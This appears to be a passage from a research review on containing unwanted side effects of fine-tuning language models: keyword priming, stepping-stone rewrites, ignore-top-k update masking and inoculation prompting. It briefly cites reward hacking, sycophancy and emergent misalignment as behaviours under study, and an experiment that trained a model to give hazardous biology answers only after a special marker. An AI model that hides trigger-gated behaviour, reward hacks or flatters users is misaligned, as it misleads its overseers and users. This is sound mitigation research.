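For facts, the most direct tests come from Sun and colleagues, who developed two methods to reduce priming.

The stepping-stone method uses a language model to rewrite passages in which a keyword is very improbable. The rewrite introduces the idea through intermediate steps, which spreads the surprise over several words. Sun and colleagues tried this on 48 texts, the four that had caused the most priming for each of the 12 keywords. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama.

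The stepping-stone method also reduced priming more than simple paraphrasing or adding the text's logical consequences did, so its benefit does not come only from more varied text. Because the researchers chose the texts with the most priming, some scores might have fallen in a second run anyway, but this would not explain why the stepping stones did better than the alternatives.

The other method, which they call ignore-top-k, changes the weight updates. Sun and colleagues discovered it by accident. They had expected the largest updates to contain what the model needed to learn, and keeping only the top 15% did preserve the new text, along with the priming. When they kept a lower slice instead, priming fell. They then tried the reverse of the usual practice, removing the largest 8% of updates and keeping the rest:

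1. Calculate the weight updates as usual.
2. Rank them by size.
3. Set the largest 8% to zero.
4. Apply the others.

In PaLM-2, removing the largest updates cut the median priming score by 96%, with little effect on how well the model learned the passage or predicted ordinary Wikipedia text. Removing only the largest 4% had a mild effect. The method also worked in Gemma and Llama, though Sun and colleagues do not know why. The largest updates may make a word more likely in general, while many smaller ones are enough to tie it to its original context.

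These methods reduce intrusion, but the tests do not show whether a model can still use the fact when it is relevant. Sun and colleagues measured learning by the probability of the keyword in the original passage, which is close to testing whether the model has memorised a sentence. If relevant use and intrusion come from the same learned associations, as Huang and colleagues' account suggests, reducing intrusion could also reduce relevant use.

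### Methods tested on facts and on traits

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on one kind of content or the other:

| Method | Traits tested | Facts or knowledge tested |
|---|---|---|
| Persona-preserving penalty | Goblin mentions, reward hacking, misalignment from financial advice | None |
| Earlier training of the default assistant | Goblin mentions, sycophancy, reward hacking | None |
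| Inoculation prompting | Language, capital letters, misalignment, sycophancy, reward hacking | Hazardous biology and a persona's biography |
| Training later layers | Unsafe advice, sycophancy | None |
| Stepping stones and ignore-top-k | None | Priming by single passages |

The biology experiment comes closest to directly testing inoculation on knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trained a model to give hazardous answers after a special marker and to refuse the same questions without it. In ordinary use the marker is absent, so the model refuses. But the training data included explicit refusals, so the result does not show that the marker alone would have kept the knowledge out of ordinary answers.

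Slocum and colleagues ran an experiment with a similar design, although they did not call it inoculation. They used a system prompt that told the model to pretend a claim was true. The experiment suggests that a prompt can confine a fact as well as a trait, but the same objection applies, because the fixed prompt may have become a cue.

The persona-preserving penalty could be harder to apply to facts. It compares answers to a sample of questions, and a planted baking temperature would affect very few of those answers unless the sample included questions about baking. To choose such questions, a developer would have to know where the fact is likely to appear. The penalty might also prevent the default assistant from using the fact when a user needs it.
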